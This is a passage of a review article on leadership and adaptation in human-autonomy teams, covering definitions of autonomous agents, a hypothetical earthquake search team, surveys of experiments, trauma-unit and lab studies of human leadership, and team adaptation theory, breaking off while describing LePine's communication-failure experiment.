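# Leadership and adaptability in human-autonomy teams

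## What it means for a human-autonomy team to be led and to adapt

A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and one or more autonomous agents who have distinct roles and work interdependently toward a common goal. An agent here is a machine team member that chooses some of its own actions. These teams have flown reconnaissance missions, searched for disaster victims and diagnosed patients, mostly in simulations and video games.

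Psychologists have long studied leadership and adaptation in all-human teams. Team leadership is the work of making sure a team gets what it needs, whoever does it. Team adaptation is a change in how a team works in response to a change in its situation. Adding a machine to the team affects both. The machine may be the first member to detect that a plan has failed and may have the most data for making a new one, but the people on the team are still responsible for the result.

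### Agents and ordinary automation

Researchers use several names for human-autonomy teams. In *Human-Agent Team Dynamics*, a review of 101 articles from 2004 to 2021, Iftikhar and colleagues write that a human-agent team must have at least one person and one agent who interact, share a goal, depend on each other's work and hold distinct roles. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a scoping review, places teaming at the far end of a scale that runs from co-existence through cooperation to collaboration, and adds a social bond between the members.

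It is harder to say what separates an agent from a clever piece of equipment. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare two machines that a military pilot might depend on. The pilot sets heading and altitude on an autopilot much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil from a dangerous mission on which a drone replaced a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on the decisions of both machines, but the autopilot performs a fixed function that the pilot can check, while the drone must decide for itself when and how to help.

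Lyons and colleagues describe automation as doing a narrow, well-defined task within limits that its designer or operator set beforehand. An autonomous system makes decisions independently of human control, pursues goals, and can respond to situations it was not designed for. The distinction is not sharp, since both kinds of machine run on algorithms, and Lyons and colleagues concede that it depends partly on who is judging. Autonomy is also separate from sociability. A robotic baby seal built for companionship can draw warm responses without any autonomy, while a warehouse cart that chooses its own goals may have no social relationship with anyone.

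One term invites confusion. Adaptive automation changes how much it does by itself, for instance when sensors pick up signs that an operator has too much to do. It can still be plain automation, because the designer fixed both the threshold and the response. With adaptable automation a person makes the change. (Some researchers, Iftikhar and colleagues among them, call this adjustable automation.)

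### A search for survivors

Suppose a team of three is searching an earthquake-damaged town for survivors. A dispatcher works at a console, a medic moves through the streets, and an agent coordinates six drones, choosing their routes and marking likely survivors on a shared map. The plan is to sweep the town from north to south. Halfway through, two drones pick up signs of life in the south, and a wall collapses across the medic's road.

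In an advisory role, the agent recommends that the team break off the northern sweep, and the dispatcher decides. In a directive role, it tells the medic to go south by the river path, and the rescue service expects her to comply. The message on her screen might be worded the same way in both cases, but she or the dispatcher is free to reject it only when the agent's role is advisory.

In an adaptive role, the agent's own work changes. When the dispatcher has too many radio calls to handle, the agent might take over sorting new sightings and hand the task back once the calls slow down. Each handover is a transfer of control, meaning that a decision passes from a person to an agent or the other way. Both an agent that advises and one that gives orders can be adaptive in this sense. An agent that directs people may also be rigid, for example by giving them yesterday's route after the wall has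 collapsed.

The example is invented, but a similar case has been studied in the laboratory. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) describes a simulated combat rescue in which an AI flew a drone in search of hostages. The automation was adaptable, meaning that the AI's human partner controlled whether the drone ran fully on its own.

### Leadership, authority and legitimacy

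The functional approach defines leadership by the work a leader does rather than by a title. *Team leadership* (Zaccaro, Rittman and Marks, 2001) adopts a principle from 1962 that a leader must meet, personally or through others, any group need that nobody is meeting properly. It treats leadership as social problem solving, in which somebody has to diagnose what stands in the team's way, plan a remedy, and carry it out among other people.

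Their account also limits leadership to situations where several courses are open and someone must choose. The team needs no leader when the situation dictates the response, so a drone that flies home on a low battery is not leading anyone. Deciding whether the remaining drones should finish the north or turn south is leadership, even if the decision takes four seconds.

Zaccaro and colleagues assume a hierarchical team in which one person holds the leader's role. *Leadership in teams*, by Morgeson, DeRue and Karam, takes a wider view. It argues that leadership can come from four sources inside and outside the team, and it lists 15 functions that leadership serves. When leadership is treated as a set of functions, such as setting goals, assigning tasks and monitoring progress, team members can divide them. Under designated leadership, one member performs these functions across time and tasks,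 while under shared leadership several members lead, either at the same time or in turn.

This definition allows agents as well as people to perform the functions. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) proposes asking who, in any mixed group, frames the problem, who generates options and challenges them, who redirects the work, who decides, and who answers for the outcome. The person nominally in charge may not realize that others perform some of these functions. If the agent puts three routes on the dispatcher's screen and she picks one, she has made the decision, but the agent has framed it by determining which routes she considered.

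The agent in that case has influence because its output changes what other members do, and it needs no rank for that. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) ties authority instead to the decision rights and the expectation of compliance that an organisation attaches to an output. The dispatcher has authority because the rescue service gave her the right to assign sectors. The service could give the agent the same right by rewriting its procedures, without changing the agent's code.

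The same work defines legitimacy in the sociological sense, as whether people regard such an arrangement as appropriate. Philosophers and lawyers also ask whether a leader has the right to direct others, which a team's approval cannot settle by itself. It is clearer to use "legitimacy" for this right and "acceptance" for people's willingness to follow a leader, because either can exist without the other. A medic may willingly obey an agent that nobody had the right to put in charge, or ignore one that the service appointed properly.

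### Why adaptation belongs with leadership

*Shedding Light on Team Adaptation* (Georganta, Stracke and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition under which a team adapts by adjusting its processes in response to a disruption that requires it. The disruption may come from outside the team, as with the fallen wall, or from inside, as when a replacement takes over from the medic. *Understanding team adaptation* (2006) presents adaptation as a series of phases. In the version that Georganta and colleagues follow, the first phase is assessing the situation.

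Adaptation is distinct from both performance and adaptability. Many earlier studies took good results after a change as evidence that a team had adapted. Georganta and colleagues instead observed behaviour directly in two laboratory experiments with 144 teams, and found that carrying out the adaptation process did not always lead to high performance. Adaptability is the capacity to adapt, which a team may have for years without needing it.

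An agent can also adapt without its team adapting, as when it re-routes its drones perfectly while the medic keeps walking toward the fallen wall. According to *Human-Agent Team Dynamics*, earlier work on adaptability in these teams focused on the agents.

Adapting to a disruption requires leadership as Zaccaro and colleagues define it. Someone must notice that the plan no longer fits, choose among the alternatives and get the others to move, which correspond to the diagnosing, planning and carrying out in their definition. A team doing routine work can follow its plan with little leadership. A disruption reopens choices that the plan had settled and leaves little time to make them, so any doubt about who may change the plan becomes harmful. In the example, the agent detects the southern signals first. If it may only advise, and the dispatcher is busy on the radio, the information goes unread.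 If it may redirect the medic, the team moves sooner but possibly to the wrong place, because the agent lacks the information that the river path has flooded.

Human-autonomy teams may find it harder to adapt than all-human teams. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a scoping review that draws on aviation research, describes human-autonomy teams that struggled to reorganise when they met novel challenges, and suggests a structural rigidity that all-human teams did not have. The review cites only one study for this rigidity, so the finding justifies a closer look at the experiments but can't yet be generalised.

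### Three questions about a machine that leads

An agent's competence as a leader needs a measure other than the team's success. Zaccaro and colleagues warn against the circular reasoning by which any leader of a successful team counts as effective. Success also depends on the members' skill and the conditions they face, so a team can succeed with a bad plan or fail with a good one. They suggest working out which leadership activities the task and circumstances call for, and then looking for those. For the drone agent, that would mean checking whether it noticed the southern signals promptly and assigned the medic sensibly, as well as counting survivors.

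People may follow an agent for reasons other than trust. Lyons and colleagues mention an experiment with software that planned routes for an uncrewed aircraft. When participants could see why the software recommended a change of course, compliance doubled and an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing whether people do what an agent tells them.

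Whether an agent may lead is a question about its right to command, which is easily confused with its competence. *Human-Agent Team Dynamics* cites work in which human biases harmed resource allocation while agents' decisions proved effective in medium-sized and large teams, and infers that agents may be suitable to hold authority in specific situations. The finding supports letting an agent work out how to allocate resources. Giving it the right to command requires further argument about who can overrule it and who is responsible when it errs. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* places responsibility with the people and organisations that establish, operate and oversee such arrangements, and putting an agent in a directive role would not relieve them of it.

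### What researchers have studied so far

Experiments have mostly given machines subordinate roles. Hughes and Habli searched the ACM Digital Library, IEEE and Web of Science for English-language papers from before April 2025, using the term "human ai team*", which also matches "teams" and "teaming". From 552 records, they kept 53 papers reporting 54 experimental studies. They classified the roles in each study using a scheme that psychologists had developed for human teams. In that scheme, managing means directing or overseeing others' work with authority, and advisers have no authority over the people they advise.

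People had a managing role in 20 of the studies and an advising role in 4, while the AI had a managing role in 2 and an advising role in 32.

The count of 20 probably understates how often people were in charge. In one study, participants adjusted an AI's estimate of a house price, and Hughes and Habli coded this as managing. In another, participants looked at an AI's label for a picture and then gave their own answer. Hughes and Habli did not code this as managing, although the participants made the final decision. In the largest cluster, which has 18 studies, the general arrangement is that one AI assists one person, who makes the final decision.

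Most of the teams were also very small. The review includes 58 team compositions, counting each line-up separately in the four papers that tested more than one. Of these, 34 had one person and one AI, and seven had two people and one AI, as in the search for survivors. A team of one person and one AI lacks much of what makes leadership difficult, because there is no second person whose work has to fit with the first's, and nobody who might receive conflicting instructions from a colleague and the AI.

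The coding of leadership structure looks more balanced, with one designated leader in 29 studies, several members leading at once in 22 and rotating leadership in 3. But some of the shared leadership is minimal. In a video game of car football, leadership counted as distributed because either teammate could take control of the ball. Hughes and Habli themselves doubt whether all of these groups are teams. A strict definition, requiring the AI to be more than a tool and to contribute unique capabilities, would exclude 25 of the 54 studies.

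Their search missed papers that use only the terms "human autonomy teaming" or "human agent teaming", and one of the two authors did all the coding. The older review by Iftikhar and colleagues, *Human-Agent Team Dynamics*, is therefore a useful check, since it drew on another database, Scopus, and stopped at 2021. It reports the same imbalance. Most studies had people in command, often without stating who the leader was, and none considered a scenario with an agent in command. The closest was a proposal for a team with no permanent leader, in which an agent could lead for a limited time when the team needed it. The review names both team adaptability and shared leadership as subjects that researchers had barely studied.

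Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed a broader set of 104 empirical studies from 2015 to 2025. Performance was the most frequent subject, followed by trust, explainability, decision-making and team processes. Leadership was not among the most common subjects. The search ended in August 2025, the latest cut-off of the three, so experiments published since then may have begun to address leadership.

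## Leadership in human teams: theory, field observation and measured effects

Nearly everything psychologists know about team leadership comes from studies of all-human teams. They have produced many lists of what leaders do, but fewer good measurements of how much difference a leader makes.

### The functions and who performs them

The functional approach is based on the psychologist Joseph McGrath's principle that a leader sees to a group's unmet needs. The principle doesn't specify those needs, so Zaccaro and colleagues use a 1991 classification by Edwin Fleishman and others, which sorts 13 functions into four categories. Two of the categories cover planning and two cover carrying out the plan.

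Planning begins with information, which the leader has to acquire, organise and evaluate. In the earthquake search described earlier, the dispatcher does this work when she asks the fire service which streets are passable. Much of it faces outward, because most of a team's problems start in its surroundings. The leader then uses the information to solve problems, which means identifying what the task requires, making a plan and communicating it. The dispatcher might decide that the school comes before the warehouse, and tell the medic why and what will count as having finished there. (A good briefing can also help a team adapt later, when the plan fails.)

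Once the work starts, the leader manages people and materials. Managing people includes finding, assigning, training, motivating and monitoring them. The dispatcher does this when she calls in a second medic because the first has been working for fourteen hours. Managing materials includes obtaining and maintaining equipment such as drone batteries. Zaccaro and colleagues point out that most classifications neglect managing materials, although a team without equipment will fail however motivated its members are.

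Morgeson and colleagues link their own list of 15 functions to a cycle in which teams alternate between a transition phase, when they plan and take stock, and an action phase, when they do the work. Teams need different things from a leader in each phase. The paper also identifies four sources of leadership, based on whether a leader is inside or outside the team and whether they lead formally or informally. On the search team, the dispatcher is a formal leader inside the team. The medic becomes an informal one if the others turn to her when they reach a collapsed building. A duty officer at headquarters leads formally from outside, and a retired engineer who knows the town's buildings and takes the team's phone calls might lead informally from outside.

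Researchers had to watch teams at work to learn how a leadership function passes from one person to another during a job, which a list of functions does not show.

### Handing over the lead in a trauma unit

In *Dynamic Delegation*, Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006) studied the resuscitation unit of an American trauma centre, where teams stabilise patients injured in shootings, crashes and similar events. The paper gives the hospital a pseudonym, but Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, identified it as the Shock Trauma Center in Baltimore.

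Each team there works together for 15 to 60 minutes, from a patient's arrival until the patient is stable. The attending surgeon is the most senior member, followed by a fellow, who has finished residency and is doing an extra year of training. Next are three to six residents, some of them only days into a rotation of a month or two. An anaesthesiologist, a nurse and a technician complete the team. Shifts vary in length and each new patient gets a different resident and nurse, so some members may never have worked together before.

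The researchers spent more than 250 hours watching the treatment of about 175 patients and interviewed 33 staff members. They began by asking who the leader was, expecting a simple answer. Some named one leader, though they disagreed about which one, and others named two. Most named three: the attending, the fellow and the resident who had admitted the patient.

Any of the three could set the treatment strategy, monitor the others, teach, or treat the patient directly, but staff insisted that only one of them should direct the team at a time. Motivating people, a standard part of leadership theory, was not among these tasks, apparently because staff in the unit were already motivated to save lives.

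In one case, the patient had been in a car accident. The attending strolled in a few minutes later, looked over the team, said nothing and sat down about eight feet from the bed with a soda and a chart. When the patient moaned, the attending got up, questioned the fellow, ordered some tests and procedures, and went back to his chair. Klein and colleagues call this dynamic delegation: within minutes, the lead had passed from the fellow to the attending and back.

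Leadership passed to senior doctors mainly in difficult cases. They were more likely to take over when a patient needed immediate help to survive or had unfamiliar injuries. In routine cases the resident led, the fellow watched from a short distance, and the attending often left the bedside. Attendings delegated more when they trusted the fellow and when they were confident that they could correct a junior's mistake. One fellow compared the arrangement to letting a student fly a plane while the instructor keeps a second set of controls. Some doctors also liked being in charge more than others did.

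This fluidity existed within a rigid hierarchy. An attending could overrule anyone and a fellow could overrule a resident, but nobody could overrule a superior. Klein and colleagues argue that the rigidity made the fluidity possible. A senior doctor can safely give up the lead if she is certain she can take it back, without an argument, as soon as the patient gets worse. Senior doctors in the trauma unit routinely took back tasks they had delegated, contrary to standard management advice, and the researchers saw or heard about few conflicts. The lead belonged to positions rather than particular people, so a resident who lost it had less reason to feel insulted.

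Other features of the unit helped dynamic delegation work. Written protocols guided the first minutes of treatment, and experienced nurses would fetch the attending if a resident was making mistakes. Everyone also knew that a difficult colleague would soon rotate out. Klein and colleagues think dynamic delegation could survive without these supports, but not without the hierarchy of expertise or a unit that cares about both training and treatment. Doctors need to care about training to hand over the lead, and about the quality of treatment to take it back.

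The study does not show whether dynamic delegation saved lives. It covered one hospital and did not compare results between leaders who delegated a lot and those who delegated little. The observers had no medical training and stood about ten feet from the patient. In the second round of interviews, they also presented their tentative conclusions before asking for comments, which makes the interviewees' agreement weaker evidence. About 40 percent of those interviewees endorsed the conclusions outright, and the rest suggested changes.

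*Team leadership and coordination in trauma resuscitation* (Yun, Faraj and colleagues, 2003) provides some evidence on effectiveness. The researchers spent six months observing admissions, shadowing teams and interviewing specialists. They concluded that directive leadership worked better when the patient was severely injured or the team was inexperienced, while empowering leadership worked better when the injuries were less severe or the team was experienced. This fits the pattern of senior doctors stepping in when cases become serious, although the two studies are not fully independent because Yan Xiao worked on both.

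Dynamic delegation also assumes that the senior person knows more. This is usually true of surgeons, but it would be a poor assumption for the search team, where the drone agent detects signs of life before the dispatcher does. Klein and colleagues mention firefighting crews in which authority instead moves to whoever has the relevant knowledge, regardless of rank.

### Claiming and granting

In the trauma unit, three positions shared leadership, with one leading at a time. Most writers on shared leadership mean something looser and more informal, which can exist alongside an official leader. *Exploratory Literature Review on Shared Leadership to Aid Collaboration and Function Allocation* examines all-human organisations for ideas that human-autonomy teams could borrow, and identifies decentralisation and mutual influence as promising mechanisms.

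Some leadership functions may be easier to share than others. *Leadership in self-managing virtual teams* starts from a puzzle its authors had often noticed in open-source software projects and in student teams working online. Leadership of everyday work seemed to be spread widely and to shift from person to person, yet the successful teams often had one or two strong leaders who set the overall direction.

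In teams without ranks, members have to work out among themselves who leads. DeRue and Ashford (2010), in *Who Will Lead and Who Will Follow?*, explain this as an exchange of claims and grants. A person claims leadership by acting as a leader, and the others grant it by treating that person as one. A claim can be blunt, as when LeBron James joined the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team as a 19-year-old rookie and told the press that he was its leader. It can also be as subtle as taking the chair at the head of the table, and offering that chair to a colleague is a grant. People can also claim the role of follower, for example by speaking in a meeting only when called on.

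A claim fails if nobody ever grants it. When others do grant it, the claimer tends to make stronger and more frequent claims, which bring further grants. Repeated refusals gradually lead the person to stop trying. Small early differences can therefore become a settled pattern of leaders and followers. The pattern is firmest when people see themselves in these roles, their teammates recognise the relationship, and the wider organisation endorses it.

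How easily two people settle who leads depends largely on whether they think a group can have only one leader or several. If they agree, they should have little trouble. Suppose, however, that Ana believes in a single leader and Ben believes there can be several. If Ana claims the lead first, Ben grants it, but when he later makes a claim of his own, she refuses it because she thinks the group already has its leader. If Ben leads first, Ana keeps following him, and he wonders why she never takes a turn.

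DeRue and Ashford also expect people to accept a claim more readily when it is clear, visible and credible, and when they have accepted that person's claims before. In the trauma unit, the attending's walk to the bedside was a clear claim that everyone could see, his rank made it credible, and the staff were used to granting it. Members of a group that communicates only online have far fewer such cues and can easily misread each other's claims. Engineers who build claiming and granting into software face the same difficulty.

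DeRue and Ashford offered propositions but no data. Marchiondo, Myers and Kopelman (2015), in *The relational nature of leadership identity construction*, tested part of the theory with a video scene acted by avatars. Viewers rated a character higher as a leader when a teammate accepted the character's claim to lead. When the teammate rejected the claim, viewers rated the teammate higher. But when the character granted leadership instead of claiming it, the teammate's reply made no difference to the ratings. A version without video produced the same results. The viewers, though, were onlookers with no stake in who led.

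*Stepping into the Breach*, a study of 367 people, examined followers who already have a formal leader. The leader's behaviour predicted whether followers granted leadership or claimed it for themselves, and followers' trust in the leader helped explain this link.

All of this concerns whom a group accepts as its leader, and leaves open who has the right to lead.

### Effect sizes and their limits

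Meta-analyses have found modest links between leadership and team performance. *What type of leadership behaviors are functional in teams?* (Burke et al., 2006) separated task-focused leader behaviour from person-focused behaviour. Task-focused behaviour correlated at 0.33 with perceived team effectiveness and 0.20 with team productivity. Person-focused behaviour correlated at 0.36 and 0.28 with the same measures.

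Wang, Waldman and Zhang (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of Shared Leadership and Team Effectiveness*, reported an average correlation of 0.34 between shared leadership and team effectiveness, a broad category that included members' attitudes as well as their results. D'Innocenzo, Mathieu and Kukenberger (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Different Forms of Shared Leadership–Team Performance Relations*, found a correlation of 0.21 with team performance. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other, which here is about 12 percent for effectiveness and about 4 percent for performance.

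Even these numbers may be too high. In much of the underlying research, team members or their managers rate the team's performance, and members often rate its leadership too. Someone who enjoys being on a team is likely to rate both highly, so the two scores rise together whatever the leader did. People who know that a team succeeded may also remember its leadership more favorably.

A correlation between shared leadership and team performance also doesn't show which came first. Zaccaro and colleagues stress that leadership and team processes influence each other, and members of a team that is already doing well may find it easier to let one another lead. Having skilled members might also lead to both shared leadership and good results.

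Researchers have often measured shared leadership by asking members how widely their team shares it and averaging the answers, which hides who influences whom. Some now ask each member about every colleague and map the replies as a network.

Researchers also know little about timing. *The Importance of Time in Team Leadership Research*, a review, found little work on how leadership changes over time within a team. A survey at the end of a project would miss a handover like the trauma surgeon's, which took minutes. Research on emergencies is also limited. *Shared Leadership in Healthcare Action Teams* (2021), a systematic review of English-language literature from before November 2017, included 33 articles.

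### A randomised test of leaders

One way to avoid these problems is to give the same leader several different teams and score the results objectively. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) did this in a laboratory experiment with 249 leaders, after preregistering their main predictions.

The teams worked on hidden-profile problems, puzzles that no member has enough clues to solve alone. In one, a team had to identify a rare fish and the virus making it ill, each from five options. The leader and three followers each received eight clues, four shared with the whole team and four private. Some clues ruled out an option, such as a report that the fish lacked the yellow spots of a Yellowfish. Others were accurate but useless, such as the fact that Greenfish migrate to find food.

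The leader questioned the followers by text chat under a time limit and then divided 100 percentage points among the options. Sometimes the clues were not enough to identify a single fish, and the best possible answer was to split the points evenly between two.

Each leader worked with six randomly assigned groups of human followers and six groups of AI followers, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half of the leaders started with the human groups and the rest with the AI groups. Because the human followers were assigned at random, a leader whose groups kept doing well was probably contributing to their success. Weidmann and colleagues also tested the leaders beforehand on typing, solo versions of the puzzles and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. This let them separate skill at leading from skill at puzzles.

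Leaders had a large effect on their groups' scores. Replacing an average leader with one who was a standard deviation better raised a group's score by about 0.65 standard deviations, or about 0.55 after allowing for the skills tested beforehand. *Leadership Skills* (2025), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, charts an effect of roughly 0.61 for teams with human followers and 0.67 for teams with AI followers. Across both kinds of team, leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53 percent of the problems, compared with 10 percent for leaders one standard deviation below average, whose typical answers were close to guesses.

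These effects are much larger than one would expect from the correlations in the meta-analyses. The design probably accounts for part of the gap, because followers could talk only to the leader and only the leader gave the answer. If the leader asked nothing useful, the group had no other way to pool its clues, whereas on most real teams someone else could have spoken up.

Good leaders asked more questions than bad ones, had more back-and-forth conversations and were more likely to use words like "we" and "us", but they did not write more. They also did better on tests of fluid intelligence, reading emotions in faces and assigning workers to suitable jobs. They did not differ from weaker leaders in age, gender, ethnicity or education. Eagerness to lead was a poor guide to leadership ability, since the people most willing to lead tended to be overconfident. The findings about conversation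 come from exploratory analysis, and no leaders were randomly assigned to ask more questions, so asking may improve a team's results or may just be something that capable people do.

Leaders who did well with AI followers also tended to do well with people. The correlation was 0.81 (95 percent confidence interval 0.72 to 0.88) after correcting for measurement error, and 0.67 without the correction. Six puzzles give only a rough score for each leader, so the corrected figure estimates what the correlation would be if both tests were perfectly accurate. Controlling for the skills tested beforehand lowered the corrected correlation to 0.69 and the uncorrected one to 0.52.

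Testing human leaders with AI teams cost $23 per participant, compared with $114 for human teams, and did not require gathering a group of people at the same time. However, leaders who expressed more positive emotion got better results from human teams, but not reliably from AI ones. Some leaders also said that strong human followers were better at filtering information and occasionally suggested a way to tackle the puzzle. Weidmann and colleagues had not yet checked whether scores on either test predict success in an actual job.

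The AI agents in this experiment were followers. They held clues and answered a person's questions, but never set a goal, assigned work or made the final decision. The correlation of 0.81 is therefore evidence about how well people lead AI agents. Testing whether the agents can lead would require an experiment that puts them in charge of people.

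## Adaptation in human teams: theory and training experiments

The puzzles in that experiment stayed the same while a group worked on them. Psychologists who study team adaptation instead change the task partway through, or move a trained team into unfamiliar conditions, and watch how it copes. They disagree about what a team needs to cope, with some emphasising the knowledge members share and others the way members interact.

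### The adaptation cycle

*Understanding team adaptation*, by Burke, Stagl, Salas, Pierce and Kendall, presents a widely used theory of adaptation as a four-phase cycle. A team assesses its situation, forms a plan, carries it out and learns from the result, which prepares it for the next change. The theory covers both foreseeable changes and surprises. Its definition of adaptive performance, which *Adaptive Team Performance* quotes, includes changes in thinking as well as in behaviour, so a team can begin to adapt by changing its view of what it has to do, before its behaviour changes.

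Each phase can fail in a different way. In the earthquake search, the medic can see the fallen wall but the dispatcher can't. If the medic is too busy looking for a way round to report it, the dispatcher goes on assessing the situation with outdated information. Even if the medic reports that the road is blocked, the dispatcher might expect a ten-minute delay when in fact the whole street is unsafe.

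*Teams in a New Era* describes a scheme that separates these two errors into different steps: recognise a change, reframe the situation, respond, and reflect. Reframing is easy to skip when the signs of trouble look familiar. Salas, Sims and Burke (2005), in *Is There a "Big Five" in Teamwork?*, imagine an emergency team treating a patient with dizziness, chest pain and difficulty breathing for an anxiety attack. As he gets worse, the doctors realise that he is having a heart attack and that the treatment they had begun no longer fits.

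Planning can fail because the new plan covers only part of the team. The dispatcher might send the medic south without moving any drones to check the route ahead of her. A good plan can still fail in execution if the medic misses the radio call. Learning fails if the team finds the survivors but never records that the river path floods, because it could then send someone down the same path next time.

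Georganta, in a doctoral dissertation, developed rating scales that let observers score a team on each of the four phases. Assessment, planning and execution each predicted performance after a change, but learning and the overall process score did not. The result for learning may not mean that the phase is unimportant, since a lesson learned from one disruption should mainly help with the next. Teams that had faced earlier changes carried out the process better and needed less time to decide what to do in a novel task.

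Teams do not always go through the phases in order. Georganta (2021), in *Diving Deep into Team Adaptation*, found that sequences outside the theory were more frequent in high-performing teams, and proposed adding movements back and forth between phases. The cycle is therefore more useful as a list of tasks than as a fixed sequence. For example, a dispatcher who discovers halfway through a plan that the river path has flooded ought to go back to assessment.

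### Shared knowledge, monitoring and backup

Leadership and adaptability are two of the five components of teamwork that Salas and colleagues identified from 20 years of research. The others are mutual performance monitoring, backup behaviour and team orientation, which is a preference for working with others and a willingness to put the team's goals first. Much of their argument is about how the five components depend on one another.

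The theory of team adaptation starts from shared mental models, which are team members' common understanding of the task, the equipment and each other's jobs. For example, a dispatcher who knows that a medic has to stop at every doorway might expect her to spend half an hour on a street. If she is still there after an hour, the dispatcher can tell that something is wrong. Salas and colleagues call this mutual performance monitoring, which means keeping track of teammates' work while doing one's own. A dispatcher who didn't know the medic's normal pace could see her location on a map but couldn't tell from it that she was delayed.

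Monitoring shows who needs help. A teammate can then provide backup by coaching the person, helping with the task, or taking it over. Backup differs from ordinary helpfulness because it responds to a real need, such as a workload that one member can't manage. Unneeded help can do harm by taking the helper away from other work. When the need is real, moving work from one member to another is a way for the team to adapt. Salas and colleagues therefore propose that effective adaptation requires adequate shared models, monitoring and backup.

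The members' models need to be similar enough for everyone to work toward the same goal, but they do not have to match exactly. If everyone saw the task in the same way, the team would have fewer alternative ideas when its plan failed. The models matter more under stress, when people talk less and rely more on guessing what the others will do. Trust also matters, because members who distrust each other may see monitoring as spying.

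A leader helps a team adapt largely through its other members. Salas and colleagues describe the leader as keeping the shared model accurate, watching for changes inside and outside the team, and setting the expectation that members will monitor and support each other. They offer these links as propositions to test and acknowledge that their account of leadership is mostly theoretical. Monitoring is especially hard to test because a member who watches closely and sees no mistakes looks the same as one who isn't watching.

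### Adaptation as a change in interaction

Gorman, Dunbar and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems*, describe an experiment that timed people tying shoelaces, either alone or in pairs, with each partner holding one lace and using one hand. People working alone did not improve with practice, because they were already expert. Pairs started slower and needed about 20 trials to approach the speed of one person. The partners' hands tended to move in sync, and the more they did so, the longer the knot took.

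Both partners already knew how to tie knots, but they had to learn to move at the same time without mirroring each other, a skill that belonged to the pair. Gorman and colleagues think much of teamwork is like this. They treat a team as a dynamical system, a set of connected parts that influence each other over time and produce patterns that no single part contains.

An attractor is a pattern that the system settles into. A perturbation is an outside disturbance that pushes the system off its path. The system may then return to the old attractor or move to a new one. The time it takes to return, called the relaxation time, indicates how stable the attractor is. On this view, a team adapts by reorganising how its members interact, whether or not any member's knowledge has changed.

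The approach has some mathematics behind it, most developed for the simple case of two people keeping a rhythm. Gorman and colleagues use an equation known as the circle map:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + Ω − (K/2π) sin(2πθₙ)

Here θₙ is the phase of the movement at step n, or how far it is through its cycle. Ω is the ratio of speeds that the two people intend to keep, and K is the strength of the coupling between them, for example how well they can see each other. The model predicts that a one-to-one rhythm is the most stable, that some other ratios are much harder to hold, and that stronger coupling makes any ratio easier. Pairs moving their index fingers at set ratios mostly behaved as predicted, although people could fill in what they missed when their view was interrupted very briefly. For search teams, whose members exchange reports and decisions, the equation is only an analogy, but it suggests why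 they might need to talk more when they try an unfamiliar way of working together.

Researchers have also applied these ideas to a more realistic task, in which a pilot, a navigator and a photographer fly a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground. The researchers recorded when key exchanges happened at each target and combined the times into a coordination score. The score tended to drift in one direction over short periods and then swing back over longer ones. Gorman and colleagues compare this to balancing a rod on the palm, where erratic hand movements keep the rod upright. Small irregularities in a team's coordination may likewise keep its overall performance steady.

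In another study of drone teams, crews flew four 40-minute missions with a light workload and a fifth with a heavy one. Over the first four missions, their conversation became coherent over longer stretches, with remarks relating to things said much earlier. This effect weakened in the fifth mission. Gorman and colleagues suggest that the heavy workload may have pushed the teams back toward a beginner's state, though the members presumably still knew their individual jobs.

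### What each view predicts

If adaptation depends on shared knowledge, teams with accurate and compatible mental models should adapt best, and time spent together should help because it builds those models. A trainer should then explain how the jobs fit together and perhaps have members practise each other's roles.

The dynamical view suggests instead that trainers should disrupt a team while it is learning the task, because a disturbance has a large effect on a coordination pattern that is still forming and little effect on a highly stable one. The members then have to find several ways of coordinating before any one way becomes fixed. A long history together could even be a disadvantage. *Team coordination dynamics* (2010) reported that teams with mixed membership, who had not worked together for long, were more adaptive. However, teams with more stable coordination tended to overcome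 more of the experimenters' roadblocks.

The two views overlap. Salas and colleagues also warn that habit can blind a team to changes around it, and Gorman and colleagues accept that a theory of teams must take account of individual abilities. In practice, they differ over what to train, and a few experiments bear on that question.

### Briefing teams for the unfamiliar

Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000), in *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation*, assigned 237 undergraduates to 79 three-member tank platoons in a simple computer simulation. They varied whether teams were trained in how to interact, what kind of briefing the leader gave, and whether the team then fought in a routine or novel environment.

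The briefings and the training both affected members' mental models, and teams with better models communicated and performed better. Marks and colleagues also found that mental models and communication predicted performance more strongly in novel environments than in routine ones. This is consistent with shared understanding helping a team mainly when its usual procedure stops working. Salas and colleagues cite this research as evidence that richer information from a leader makes members' models more accurate and more alike.

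Of the experiments here, this one gives the clearest link between something a leader does and a team's ability to adapt. But the researchers manipulated the briefings and the training, and measured the mental models without manipulating them, so teams that formed better models may also have differed in other ways that helped them. The platoons met the novel environment after their preparation, so the experiment tests whether a team can transfer its skills to new conditions, not whether it can notice mid-task that conditions have changed.

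### A link that fails without warning

Jeffery LePine studied that harder problem by breaking a communication link. In *Team adaptation and postchange performance* (2003), the link failed suddenly for 73 teams. In *Adaptation of Teams in Response to Unforeseen Change* (2005), the same link failed gradually for 64 teams of three students.

The students judged how threatening a series of aircraft were. Each had the role of Alpha, Bravo or Charlie and could interpret only certain measurements. Bravo could measure how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but only Charlie knew how to interpret the measurement, so Bravo had to send it to Charlie. Alpha collected recommendations from the other two and made the final decision.

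In the 2005 experiment, the teams judged 83 aircraft. From the 44th onward, Bravo's figure sometimes failed to reach Charlie, and after the 63rd it never arrived, although Bravo could still select the command to send it. Since Bravo and Charlie could not exchange text messages, the most efficient solution was for Bravo to send the figure to Alpha, who would type it out for Charlie.

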